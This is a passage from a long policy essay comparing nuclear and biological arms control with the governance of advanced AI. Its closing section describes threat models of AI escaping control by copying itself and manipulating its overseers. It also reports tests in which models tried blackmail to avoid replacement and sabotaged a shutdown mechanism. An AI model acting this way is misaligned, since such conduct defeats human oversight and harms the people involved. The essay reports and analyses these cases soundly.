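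He argues that nuclear forces are so complicated, and react so fast, that nobody can foresee how small faults will combine. Safety measures can also create new dangers. In 1968 a bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule in Greenland, where it had been flying to check that the American warning radar was still standing. If one of the bombs had gone off, it might have destroyed both the radar and the plane, and commanders might have concluded that the Soviet Union had attacked.

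Organisations also hide their mistakes, which makes it harder to learn from them. The submarine commanders tried to suppress the B-59 story for almost forty years, and in 2008 the US Air Force still kept its records of Maultsby's flight top secret.

Waltz replied that accidents had happened for decades without leading to war. A country whose forces can survive an attack can wait to see whether a warning is real before responding. This is a good answer in principle, but nuclear states have not taken full advantage of their ability to wait. SIPRI estimates that between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads were on high alert on ballistic missiles in January 2026. Waltz's argument would be stronger if those warheads took days to launch.

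False alarms have continued since the Cuban missile crisis. In November 1979, data from a training exercise got into the American warning system, and screens showed a massive Soviet attack. Officers checked radar and satellite data and found no sign of an attack. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system indicated five incoming missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that a real attack would involve far more and reported the warning as a false alarm.

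Researchers disagree about how much these cases show. Petrov did not control any missiles, and his superiors might have dismissed the warning too. It is also unclear whether Soviet leaders feared an attack during a NATO exercise that November, as many accounts claim. A list of near-misses leaves out those that are still secret and does not show how likely each one was to end in war. If 20 incidents each had a 2 per cent chance of leading to war, the chance of at least one war would have been about a third, but at 0.01 per cent each it would have been 0.2 per cent.

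The French scholar Benoît Pelopidas argues that governments credit their control of nuclear weapons for outcomes that were partly luck. Rendall, who draws on Pelopidas's work, says people resist this idea because they treat luck and skill as alternatives. A passenger who lands safely thanks the pilot, although some well-run flights still crash. Arkhipov used good judgement, but it was lucky that he was on that submarine, because the Soviet navy had not put him there to restrain the captain.

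It is hard to measure how far luck explains the absence of nuclear war, because there is only one history to examine. That history is strong evidence against a very high annual risk. With a 5 per cent chance of nuclear war each year, the world would have had only a 2 per cent chance of getting from the first Soviet test in 1949 to 2026 without one. At 1 per cent a year the chance would have been about 46 per cent, and at 0.1 per cent about 93 per cent. The absence of nuclear war is therefore only about twice as likely under a 0.1 per cent annual risk as under a 1 per cent risk, which is too small a difference to settle whether deterrence is safe or the world has merely been lucky.

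### Nuclear winter reaches the White House

In the 1980s, estimates of the damage from a nuclear war rose sharply. In 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan and four colleagues reported that smoke from burning cities could cause a "nuclear winter". Soviet scientists reached similar results with their own model. Sagan took the findings to the public before they appeared in a scientific journal, and he argued in *Foreign Affairs* for cutting arsenals below the level that might trigger a climate disaster.

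Research on nuclear winter reached both Reagan and Gorbachev. In a 1985 interview Reagan compared the effects of nuclear war to the volcanic eruption that had brought snow in the summer of 1816. Gorbachev later said that the work of American and Russian scientists had been a great stimulus to him. The research had much less effect on military plans. The Pentagon told Congress in 1985 that nuclear winter was possible, but argued that this strengthened the case for its existing policies of deterrence and missile defence. The following year two American climate scientists calculated a milder cooling, closer to autumn than winter, and many officials stopped paying attention.

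Sears counted nuclear winter among his four successes, which is generous, because the 1987 treaty removed missiles carrying only a few per cent of the superpowers' warheads and the deeper cuts followed the end of the Cold War. Rendall thinks Gorbachev's overtures to the West came partly from economic trouble and partly from deep concern about nuclear war. The nuclear winter research probably added to that concern. It gave Gorbachev, who already wanted disarmament, another reason to pursue it, but it did not persuade governments that wanted to keep their weapons.

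### Why the weapons stay

Rendall's *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) argues that governments adopted nuclear weapons and then kept them partly because of timing. When the weapons were new, people disagreed about whether they threatened humanity. By the time the danger was widely accepted, armies, alliances and industries had formed around the weapons, which made them hard to remove.

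The other reason is that nuclear deterrence is, according to Rendall, a "front-loaded good": the people alive now get most of its benefits, such as status and perhaps fewer conventional wars, while later generations bear most of the expected harm. A nuclear war would kill many of the people alive at the time and could damage the planet for everyone born afterwards.

The risk of nuclear war is easy to ignore because it is much smaller over one presidency than over a lifetime. At an illustrative 1 per cent a year, a president who serves eight years has about an 8 per cent chance of facing one. Over 70 years, roughly a lifetime, the chance is 1 − 0.99⁷⁰, or about 50 per cent. Rendall says only that the yearly risk is probably closer to one in a hundred than to one in a million, which leaves a wide range. At one in a thousand, the 70-year chance falls to about 7 per cent.

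Deterrence can look worthwhile to each government and still be harmful overall. If a world without nuclear weapons had two great-power wars a century, each killing 50 million people, the average would be a million deaths a year. If nuclear weapons prevented all of these wars but brought a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of a war that killed 5 billion, the average would rise to 5 million deaths a year. Yet the chance of a major war during an eight-year presidency would fall from about 15 per cent to less than 1 per cent.

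Rendall does not claim that voters make this calculation. Many already think they are in danger. In two 2018 surveys, Americans put their chance of being affected by a nuclear attack in their lifetime at nearly 50 per cent. But when researchers in the 1980s asked Americans why they had not named nuclear war as the country's most important problem, the most common answer was that it was a worry for the distant future, while unemployment and inflation were problems now.

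This explains the lack of public pressure better than it explains what governments do. A government that cared deeply about people a thousand years from now would still have to decide whether to disarm while its rivals kept their weapons. Rendall replies that an international government could enforce disarmament, and that states have chosen to put sovereignty first. He is right that they have, but no single state could have made that choice for the others. The lock-in is also only partial, because South Africa dismantled its arsenal and the superpowers destroyed tens of thousands of warheads, though the superpowers have found it much harder to stop relying on deterrence.

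### After New START

The world had more than 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s, according to L'Orient Today (2026), and 12,187 at the start of 2026. The total is still falling only because the United States and Russia are dismantling retired warheads, while the number available for use is rising.

| Usable warheads (estimates) | January 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,309 | 4,400 |
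| United States | 3,700 | 3,700 |
| China | 600 | 620 |
| France | 290 | 290 |
| Britain | 225 | 225 |
| India | 180 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | 50 | 60 |
| Total | 9,614 | 9,745 |

These are SIPRI's figures. Kristensen and Korda (2026) caution in *World nuclear forces* that part of the Russian increase reflects new information rather than new weapons. China is expanding its arsenal fastest and may have as many intercontinental missiles as Russia or the United States by about 2030, though far fewer warheads. In March 2026 President Macron ordered an increase in the French arsenal and said that France would stop publishing its size.

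The last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, New START, expired on 5 February 2026. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 missiles and bombers. Most of its verification had stopped by the time it expired. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026), inspections stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, and Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in 2023. Russia also stopped sending the required data, though both governments said they were keeping to the limits.

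Putin offered to observe the limits for another year if Washington did the same, but President Trump did not accept. A senior American official, quoted in Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026), said that a treaty with only one other nuclear power was "simply inappropriate" when it left out China's growing arsenal and Russia's shorter-range weapons. Russia wants Britain and France included if others are to join, and China refuses to take part because its arsenal is much smaller. The Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons* notes that Russian officials promised to stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. Without inspections or exchanged data, each government must now rely on its own intelligence to judge whether the other is staying within those limits.

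In February the two governments agreed to restore high-level military contact and, according to the Kremlin, to start arms talks soon. At the end of September the Kremlin was still complaining that talks should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and repeated that nobody can win a nuclear war. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date and announced no arms control talks.

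Countries without nuclear weapons have become impatient. In May 2026 the third NPT review conference in a row ended without an agreed document. Many of these countries have turned to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans making, owning, using or threatening to use them. It had 75 parties and another 26 signatories when its first review conference opened on 30 November, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026). The conference president, Xolisa Mabhongo of South Africa, said it "defies credibility" that states could keep nuclear weapons forever and never use them.

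None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined, so the ban can influence them only indirectly, mainly by strengthening the norm that Tannenwald describes. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026) counts 42 countries that are instead giving nuclear weapons a larger role in their defence, including allies that rely on another state's arsenal.

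## Can a ban hold without inspection? Biological weapons

Campaigners for a ban on nuclear weapons can cite the Biological Weapons Convention as a precedent. It has outlawed a whole class of weapon since 1975, and every great power has joined it. Nobody inspects its members, and the Soviet Union broke it from the start, but historians know of very few other states that have built biological weapons since.

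### Why Nixon gave them up

The United States started its biological weapons programme during the Second World War. On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the country would give up these weapons and destroy its stocks. In February 1970 he added toxins, which are poisons that living things produce, but work on defences continued. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* points out that the American programme had only just reached fruition after 25 years, so the decision needs explaining.

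Biological weapons had little military value for the United States. They acted slowly and their effects were hard to predict, so commanders could not easily plan a battle around them. The country also had nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack. William Safire, Nixon's speechwriter, recalled asking the president whether to keep a few biological weapons as a deterrent. Nixon answered that "we'll never use the damn germs" and that he would respond to a germ attack with nuclear weapons.

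Some advisers also feared that American research would show poorer countries how to kill on a large scale cheaply. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson made this argument to Henry Kissinger, a former colleague and Nixon's national security adviser. The United States was rich and had nuclear weapons, so it benefited if weapons of mass destruction stayed expensive. According to the Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention Yet Another Nixon Legacy* (2012), Meselson had already encouraged more than 5,000 scientists to sign a petition against biological warfare, and he met Kissinger by chance at an airport while Kissinger was looking into the question.

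Pressure also came from the public and Congress. In March 1968 thousands of sheep died near an army test site in Utah after a nerve gas test, and many people objected to the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam.

Low military value was probably the most important reason Nixon gave up biological weapons. The protests were mostly about chemical weapons, yet he kept the chemical arsenal and promised only not to use lethal chemicals first. If he had mainly wanted to satisfy the protesters, he would have given up more of the chemical weapons. Public pressure helps explain why the government reviewed the subject in 1969 and why Nixon announced his decision so publicly. The fear that other countries could build biological weapons cheaply explains why Washington wanted them to follow.

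Nixon also spoke on behalf of humanity, saying that mankind already carried "too many of the seeds of its own destruction", but this was easier to say because the United States hardly needed biological weapons.

### A treaty without inspectors

Britain proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons in 1968. The Soviet Union wanted to deal with chemical and biological weapons together, but dropped this demand in 1971. Governments began signing the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it came into force in March 1975. It now has more than 185 members.

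Members of the Biological Weapons Convention promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful justification. Because the ban depends on purpose, a laboratory may study a dangerous disease to make a vaccine, but it breaks the convention if it does the same work to make a weapon. The Acheson-Lilienthal report had rejected a ban on atomic bombs partly because inspectors would have to work out what a government intended.

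A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. Nobody used this procedure until 2022, when Russia complained about US-supported laboratories in Ukraine. Only China voted with Russia, and the other three permanent members voted against.

The United States signed a treaty it could not check because it gave up almost nothing by doing so. It had already renounced biological weapons and had little reason to rebuild them even if the Soviet Union cheated, because it could retaliate with nuclear weapons, so it was not in a prisoner's dilemma. A treaty without inspection might also restrain other countries. Demanding inspectors would probably have meant no treaty at all, since Moscow would not have let them in.

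### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s. In the early 1970s Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biologist who became vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, helped persuade the leadership that the new science of genetic engineering could produce better weapons. Around 1973, after signing the convention, the government set up Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to make vaccines and medicines but secretly worked on weapons with the army. Historians estimate that the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people at its peak in the 1980s, which made it the largest of its kind in history.

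In April 1979 a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals, accidentally released anthrax, killing at least 66 people. Soviet officials said the victims had eaten contaminated meat. The KGB confiscated hospital records, but two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, hid some of their notes and samples.

The American government raised its suspicions publicly in March 1980, during the convention's first review conference, but it had no right to visit the city. The Soviet government kept to its story about the meat and sent doctors to the United States in 1988 to present it. Meselson was among the Western scientists who found the story plausible.

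Western governments learned how large the programme was from defectors. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989. The British and American governments then pressed Mikhail Gorbachev in private, and in January 1991 their experts visited four Biopreparat sites, where their hosts evaded many questions. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, left for the United States in 1992 and gave a much fuller account. Some of his claims are hard to confirm, but the two defectors agreed that the programme was very large.

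In early 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the Soviet Union had broken the convention, and in April he ordered an end to the work. In May Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the 1979 outbreak, told a Russian newspaper that the military had caused it. Meselson took a team to the city in 1992 and 1993. They mapped where the victims had been and found that most had been in a narrow zone downwind of the military laboratory on the same day.

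Russia, Britain and the United States agreed in September 1992 to visit one another's sites. The visits stopped in the mid-1990s, before any foreigner had seen Russia's main military laboratories. Russian officials later went back to denying that an offensive programme had existed. The US State Department says that Russia has one now, which Russia also denies.

### What Moscow believed

Many Soviet officials thought the Americans were cheating too. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas write in their 2012 history of the Soviet programme that military officers regarded Nixon's renunciation as a trick. The United States may have encouraged this belief. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, has written that American counter-intelligence used double agents to make Moscow think the United States still had a secret biological weapons programme. If he is right, counter-intelligence was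 undermining a treaty that another part of the American government was negotiating.

Inspections might have corrected the mistake, but several groups inside the Soviet Union had reasons to keep the programme going whatever the Americans were doing. The army had its own directorate for biological weapons. Managers at Biopreparat controlled large budgets. Biologists had fallen years behind the West under Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics and had Stalin's support, and military money gave them a chance to catch up. Very few people outside these groups knew enough to object.

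Alibek says that he believed in the American programme until December 1991, when he joined a Soviet delegation that toured former weapons sites in the United States and found no sign of one. He says officials in Moscow still wanted a report saying that the Americans were cheating. If he is right, they needed to claim that an American programme existed in order to justify their own.

Domestic interests explain the size of the Soviet programme better than fear does. The government already had thousands of nuclear warheads, so it did not need a large biological weapons programme to be able to retaliate. Inspections showing that the Americans were complying with the ban would have removed the army's best excuse for the work, but not the budgets and careers that depended on it.

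### The protocol that failed in 2001

After the Soviet admission, members of the convention began negotiating a protocol in 1995 for checking compliance. It would have required governments to declare their most relevant laboratories and accept occasional visits to them, and it would have let members request an investigation of a suspicious site. In the spring of 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, offered a compromise text of more than 200 pages.

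On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that the United States could not support the protocol, even with changes. His government gave several reasons:

- Visits would probably not catch a cheat, because weapons work and legitimate research use much of the same equipment.
- Foreign visitors might learn how the United States defended itself against biological attack.
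- They might also learn the trade secrets of American drug companies, which had the most to lose.
- The protocol could weaken controls on exports of sensitive equipment.

The argument about detection has some force. Suppose 1,000 laboratories could make biological weapons and one of them does. Suppose also that inspectors recognise a guilty laboratory nine times out of ten but wrongly suspect one innocent laboratory in twenty. If they visited all 1,000, they would probably find the guilty one, but they would also wrongly suspect about 50 others, so fewer than one in fifty of their suspicions would be correct. They could inspect the suspects more closely, but that would reveal more secrets, which is the trade-off that makes arms control difficult in general.

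Supporters of the protocol replied that it did not have to catch every cheat, because a government with a secret programme would have to make false declarations every year and get its staff to repeat them to visitors. Each visit would be another chance for someone to make a mistake. In September 2001 *The New York Times* revealed secret American research on biological defence that some experts thought came close to breaking the convention. Critics suspected that the US government had rejected visits partly to protect such projects.

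Countries other than the United States also stood in the way of an agreement. Iran and several other developing countries wanted to end the export controls, and Russia wanted definitions and thresholds that others feared would create loopholes. These governments could let the United States take the blame. In December the United States proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate, and the review conference adjourned for a year without agreement.

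The ban on chemical weapons, in force since 1997, gives some idea of what inspection can do. Its inspectors confirmed in 2023 that members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles. But Syria, which joined in 2013, hid part of its arsenal and used chemical weapons again. Inspectors are much better at checking what a government has declared than at finding what it has hidden, as Iraq's secret nuclear programme had already shown.

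### The talks in 2026

Verification returned to the agenda in 2022, when a review conference set up a working group to strengthen the convention. According to the United Nations (2026), the group's mandate includes "possible legally-binding measures". The group decides by consensus, so any delegation can block the result.

Delegates made only modest progress at a session in February 2026, according to CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026), one of the daily reports by the British analyst Richard Guthrie. They moved faster in August, and had formally or informally agreed 93.5 per cent of the draft report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026).

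That figure makes the talks look closer to success than they are. Delegates accepted each paragraph only on condition that they later agree on the whole document. The chairman also set aside some of the hardest questions, including the role of consensus in the bodies the group wants to create. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that Russia and Iran had raised objections in recent sessions. In August the United States questioned the words "legally-binding". Less than a year earlier, President Trump had told the UN General Assembly that he would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI-based verification system.

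The report will not create inspectors, even if every delegation accepts it. It would recommend one body to review scientific developments and another to promote cooperation in peaceful biology. The August compromises on verification were about which topics future discussions might cover.

The group is due to hold its last session on 7–11 December 2026 and must report to a review conference in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". A few delegates have begun to wonder whether a different forum might work better, and Guthrie suggests the 1925 Geneva Protocol. It bans the use of biological weapons, so its members could discuss how to investigate an alleged attack without also having to negotiate over trade and aid.

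### Did the ban work?

Guthrie thinks the convention has played a major part in preventing biological weapons from spreading as widely as many people feared. The table lists the best-documented programmes.

| Country | Offensive work | Position under the convention |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | First World War | Ended long before it |
| France | 1920s to about 1970, with breaks | Ended before it |
| Japan | 1930s to 1945 | Ended before it |
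| Britain | 1940 to the late 1950s | Ended before it |
| Canada | 1940s to the late 1950s | Ended before it |
| United States | 1940s to 1969 | Ended before it |
| Soviet Union | 1920s to 1992 | Broke it as a founding member |
| Rhodesia | Late 1970s | Never joined |
| South Africa | 1980s to the early 1990s | Broke it as a member |
| Iraq | 1970s to the 1990s, with breaks | Signed in 1972 but ratified only in 1991 |

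Seven of these programmes began before 1972 and three began afterwards. The convention did not end the early ones, because six had already stopped and the Soviet Union expanded the seventh. If the ban succeeded, it was by discouraging governments from starting new programmes. Three in half a century is few, given how many more countries now have skilled biologists.

The list could be missing programmes that nobody has discovered. American officials said they suspected about four countries of having biological weapons in 1972 and about ten by 1989. But such suspicions are unreliable too. In 2003 the American government wrongly said Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons.

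Most governments gave up very little when they joined the Biological Weapons Convention. Britain, Canada and the United States had already decided that they didn't need these weapons, and most other members had never tried to build them. The Soviet Union, which wanted them most, signed the convention and built them anyway. This is the main reason to doubt Sears's classification of the case as a success. A realist would say that the treaty recorded what governments had decided for other reasons.

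But the ban probably did make governments want these weapons less. States with nuclear weapons parade their missiles because open possession deters enemies and brings prestige. No government admits to having biological weapons, and a secret weapon provides neither benefit, so the convention makes cheating less useful even though cheats are rarely caught. Some of this effect comes from a revulsion against poison and disease that is much older than the convention, and nobody has found a good way to separate the two influences.

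The ban is weaker against individuals. In 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax to American journalists and politicians, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at the US Army's biological defence laboratory, though some experts doubt its evidence. The convention permits defensive work, which trains people who could misuse their skills.

A ban without inspection can therefore hold reasonably well when few governments want the weapon, but it does little to stop a government that wants it. This could become a problem if advances in biology make the weapons more useful. In August the working group's chairman pointed to recent reports that researchers had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature.

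### Scientists who stopped themselves

Scientists have sometimes restrained themselves before governments acted. In 1974 the American biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms, because nobody knew how dangerous the results might be. In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work with precautions that matched the estimated risk, but to keep postponing the most dangerous experiments. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these ideas into rules for the laboratories it funded.

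As far as anyone knows, researchers respected the pause. It was short, relatively few laboratories could do the work, and scientists had good reason to show that they could regulate themselves before Congress regulated them. But the organisers left biological weapons off the agenda while Biopreparat was starting to apply the same new genetics to weapons. A voluntary pause among scientists who publish their work offers no protection against a secret government programme.

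Another pause came too late to prevent the work that had caused alarm. Two research groups with NIH funding found that they could create a more transmissible form of bird flu. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* recounts that flu researchers agreed in 2012 to stop such experiments for 60 days. The pause eventually lasted about a year and led to new American rules for research that makes pathogens more dangerous. Both groups later published their results.

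### Mirror life

A group of scientists warned in *Science* in December 2024 against creating mirror life, which did not yet exist. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands, but life on Earth overwhelmingly uses only one form of each. A mirror organism would be made of the opposite forms. Immune systems might fail to recognise it, and so might the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check. The scientists feared that mirror bacteria could cause deadly infections in people, animals and plants and spread uncontrollably.

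Several of the scientists who gave the warning had previously hoped to create a mirror bacterium, and changed their minds after studying the risks. This makes the warning more credible, since they had something to lose by giving it. The group thought the first mirror bacterium was at least a decade away. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* notes that much of the case is extrapolation, which nobody can fully test without making the organism. Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety examined the analysis independently in 2025 and supported its key findings (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

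Governments have started to respond, mainly by restricting research funding. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026) bars federal agencies from funding the creation of mirror organisms. A scientist who fails to recognise and report forbidden research could lose federal funding for up to five years. But according to the policy, stopping such work at every American institution would require further legislation, and the policy only encourages institutions without federal money to adopt similar oversight.

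The policy covers much more than mirror life, and its wording has drawn criticism. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) quotes the Stanford epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter rules, as saying that the policy could prove either too loose or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins University, thinks it will discourage research on infectious disease in general. Huxiu also reports that no government has banned mirror life by law and that scientists disagree about whether a ban makes sense yet.

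International bodies have only given advice. In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board called the risks of self-replicating mirror life "extraordinarily high" and recommended a global forum to develop rules. UNESCO's bioethics committee wants a moratorium. The Biological Weapons Convention would cover a mirror organism made as a weapon, but probably not one made out of scientific curiosity.

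A ban on mirror life should be easier to agree on than a ban on nuclear weapons. Nobody has a mirror organism, so no army, company or ministry depends on one, and creating one has hardly any known benefits. Mirror molecules, however, are useful in medicine, and more than 20 approved drugs contain at least one mirror-image building block. Scientists who want to protect research on these molecules disagree about how close work can get to a living mirror cell before it should be banned.

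A ban on mirror life could be harder to enforce than the ban on biological weapons was, because one laboratory anywhere might be enough to cause a catastrophe. A RAND report summarised in Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* warns that there would be few reliable early signs and that it might already be too late to contain mirror life once the first experiment succeeded. It also warns that someone might pursue mirror life as a weapon, believing they could control it.

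RAND therefore advises the United States to work with other scientific powers, above all China, because an effort limited to allies could provoke the competition it was meant to prevent. The July policy makes this somewhat harder. It allows international collaboration but stops federal agencies from funding life-science research in countries of concern, which according to Huxiu include China. The two governments could still share their assessments of the danger and agree not to fund the research that creates it. Neither would have to open its military laboratories to inspection, and both have far less reason to cheat now than Soviet officials had in the 1970s.

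## Does advanced AI resemble nuclear and biological weapons?

AI would be much harder to give up than mirror life. Companies already sell it around the world, and governments expect it to bring both wealth and military power. Politicians still often compare it to older dangers such as nuclear weapons. In September 2026, a candidate to lead the United Nations called for regulating AI in a similar way to nuclear weapons, according to AFP's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026).

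### How researchers use nuclear history

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that look to nuclear history for advice about AI, and sorted them by the problem they address:

- the early years of a powerful technology, when scientists and officials first try to control it
- rivalry between states, including deterrence and technology races
- international institutions and treaties
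- safety rules within a country, often modelled on the regulation of nuclear power stations

Toby Ord studied how Soviet spies got past the Manhattan Project's security and concluded that even a very secretive AI project would stay only slightly ahead of its rivals. Aschenbrenner's plan is to build up a lead and use it for safety work, but such a small lead would leave little time for that.

Critics say AI differs too much from nuclear and biological weapons for lessons from them to help. Unlike nuclear weapons, which have one purpose, AI has thousands of uses. Software is hard to detect, private companies do most AI development, and the technology changes faster than institutions can. No event like Hiroshima has united opinion about the danger of AI.

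Hatz replies that the comparison can help even where the technologies differ, because it supplies concepts such as deterrence, helps people avoid plans that have failed, and makes bold proposals easier to discuss. This is fair, but if discovering that a nuclear policy would not work for AI also counts in favour of the comparison, the comparison can hardly fail. It is more useful to ask which similarity a particular proposal depends on, and whether that similarity holds.

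### Three technologies side by side

| | Nuclear weapons | Biological weapons | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who builds them | Governments | Mostly governments, though a skilled individual might make one | Mostly private companies |
| Civilian value | None in the weapon, but reactors supply power | None in the weapon, but similar research produces vaccines | Very high, often in the same systems that could be dangerous |
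| How visible the work is | Fairly visible, because it needs large plants and radioactive material | Hard to see, because the laboratories look ordinary | Large data centres are visible, but small ones and software are not |
| How easy copying is | Hard, because every bomb needs scarce material | Easier, because organisms reproduce and scientists publish methods | Very easy for anyone who obtains the finished model, though running it takes chips |
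| Whether harm needs a decision to attack | Usually, apart from accidents and false alarms | Usually, though a germ can escape from a laboratory | No, because a system might act against its makers' wishes |
| How far experts agree on the danger | They agree that a large war would be catastrophic, but not on how likely it is or whether it could cause extinction | They agree that the weapons are dangerous, but not on how bad the worst case is | They disagree about almost everything, including whether there is an extinction risk |

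Building AI is most like building nuclear weapons, since both need large sites and scarce components. AI is more like biology in how easily its results spread. It differs from both in its civilian value. The Acheson-Lilienthal consultants also had to separate peaceful work from weapons work, but in 1946 no country yet depended on atomic power.

### Dominance, extinction or replacement

Experts disagree unusually widely about the risk from AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) lists some published estimates of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe. The AI researcher Yann LeCun puts it at zero, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei at 10 to 25 per cent, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for decades, above 95 per cent. The figures are not strictly comparable, because Amodei's includes deliberate misuse.

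Amadori and colleagues find three main doctrines behind such estimates. According to the dominance doctrine, whoever first builds superintelligence will be able to disarm everyone else easily. According to the extinction doctrine, people will lose control of superintelligence, and this will probably kill them or leave them permanently powerless. According to the replacement doctrine, AI will take over much human work, but states and economies will carry on and nobody will seize control of the world.

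People who expect superintelligence to bring dominance and those who expect it to bring extinction both think that AI will soon speed up AI research, and that nobody could control a superintelligence unless researchers had first solved alignment. They disagree mainly about whether researchers will solve it in time. A government has a reason to race if it is confident that they will, and to hold back if it doubts it.

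The doctrines are better understood as sets of claims than as groups of people. Amadori and colleagues cite Amodei for the idea that a lead in AI could become permanent, which belongs to the dominance doctrine, but they also use one of his essays as an example of the replacement doctrine. His estimate of the risk is far from negligible.

### When success endangers the state that achieves it

Developers train an AI system rather than write out its behaviour line by line, and they cannot yet reliably check what goals it has learned. A system can achieve most goals more easily if it has more resources and isn't switched off. A capable system with the wrong goals would therefore have a reason to resist its makers, and if it planned much better than they did, they might be unable to stop it. It could copy itself to other computers or manipulate the people responsible for it. People might also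 hand over control gradually, because generals and managers who kept checking the AI's decisions would lose to rivals who didn't.

Some early evidence comes from staged tests. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic let its model Claude Opus 4 read emails implying that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. The model often tried to blackmail him. In another test, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a mechanism meant to shut it down. In 2026, AI agents broke into real organisations' systems. The tests and these incidents make it harder to dismiss the problem as fiction, though the tests do not show what a superintelligence would do.

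For theories of international politics, the most important difference between AI and nuclear weapons is that AI could endanger the government that builds it. A government can keep thousands of warheads and mainly fear the other side's, because its own stay in their silos unless someone launches them. A government that builds superintelligence could be in the greatest danger at the moment its project succeeds. Biological agents are a closer parallel. The anthrax that leaked at Sverdlovsk killed Soviet citizens but did not spread from person to person, whereas a mirror bacterium might keep spreading.

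Realists recommend strength because they assume that a state controls the power it builds. If that assumption fails, the winner of an AI race is no safer than the loser. Ordinary deterrence doesn't help much, since a threat of retaliation works only on a government that is considering an attack. A government that loses control of its AI never chose to attack. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction partly avoids this problem, because a state could sabotage a rival's AI project before it succeeded.

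Advanced AI also poses a problem for one-worldists, whose case for a world state rests on preventing war. A world state could lose control of an AI system even in peacetime. Such a state could stop a race between countries to build the system, but it would still have to decide not to build one.

This difference strengthens the institutionalists' argument most, since each rival has a selfish reason to want the other's AI under control. Sharing safety methods is still not simple. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, whose work Hatz includes, studied American cooperation with Russia and China on nuclear safety. He found that sharing complex methods requires close technical contact and considerable trust, because each side may expose sensitive information. A method for controlling AI might also make a rival's AI more useful, which a lock on a warhead hardly did for the weapon.

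Sears's two narratives could even lead to the same policy. A leader who cared only about the nation would have reason to fear its own laboratories if he believed that losing control was a serious possibility, but that belief contradicts the replacement doctrine.

### The case that AI is an ordinary technology

On this view, AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity or the microchip, so weapons are the wrong comparison. Electricity transformed armies as well as factories, but governments regulated wiring, appliances and particular weapons rather than setting up an international agency to ration it. They could likewise regulate AI in hospitals, banks and missiles without trying to control the technology itself. The European Union's AI Act already borrows from product-safety law.

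This view does not depend on slow progress, though many of its supporters expected progress to be slow. It also has some support among researchers who use the nuclear comparison. Hatz finds that these researchers tend to reject "arms race" as a description of AI competition as a whole, but accept that a race in military uses of AI is possible.

Max (2025), in *High vs. Low AGI*, objects to the label "dual-use", which AI policy borrowed from nuclear non-proliferation. He thinks it hides a split between commercial AI, which has to satisfy customers and regulators, and secret systems that states build for intelligence and war. Governments might cooperate on the commercial kind while competing over the military kind, much as Europe and Russia kept trading energy during earlier political crises. The two kinds are probably harder to separate than this suggests, since Max expects military programmes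 to adapt commercial advances, and a company's model might be the first system that nobody can control.

People who see AI as an ordinary technology are right that broad limits would be very expensive. But a widely useful technology can still be dangerous, and future AI systems, unlike electricity, might make plans and resist being switched off. If they do both, governments will need something closer to arms control for the most capable systems, even though most AI remains ordinary. Product-safety law may be enough if they do neither.

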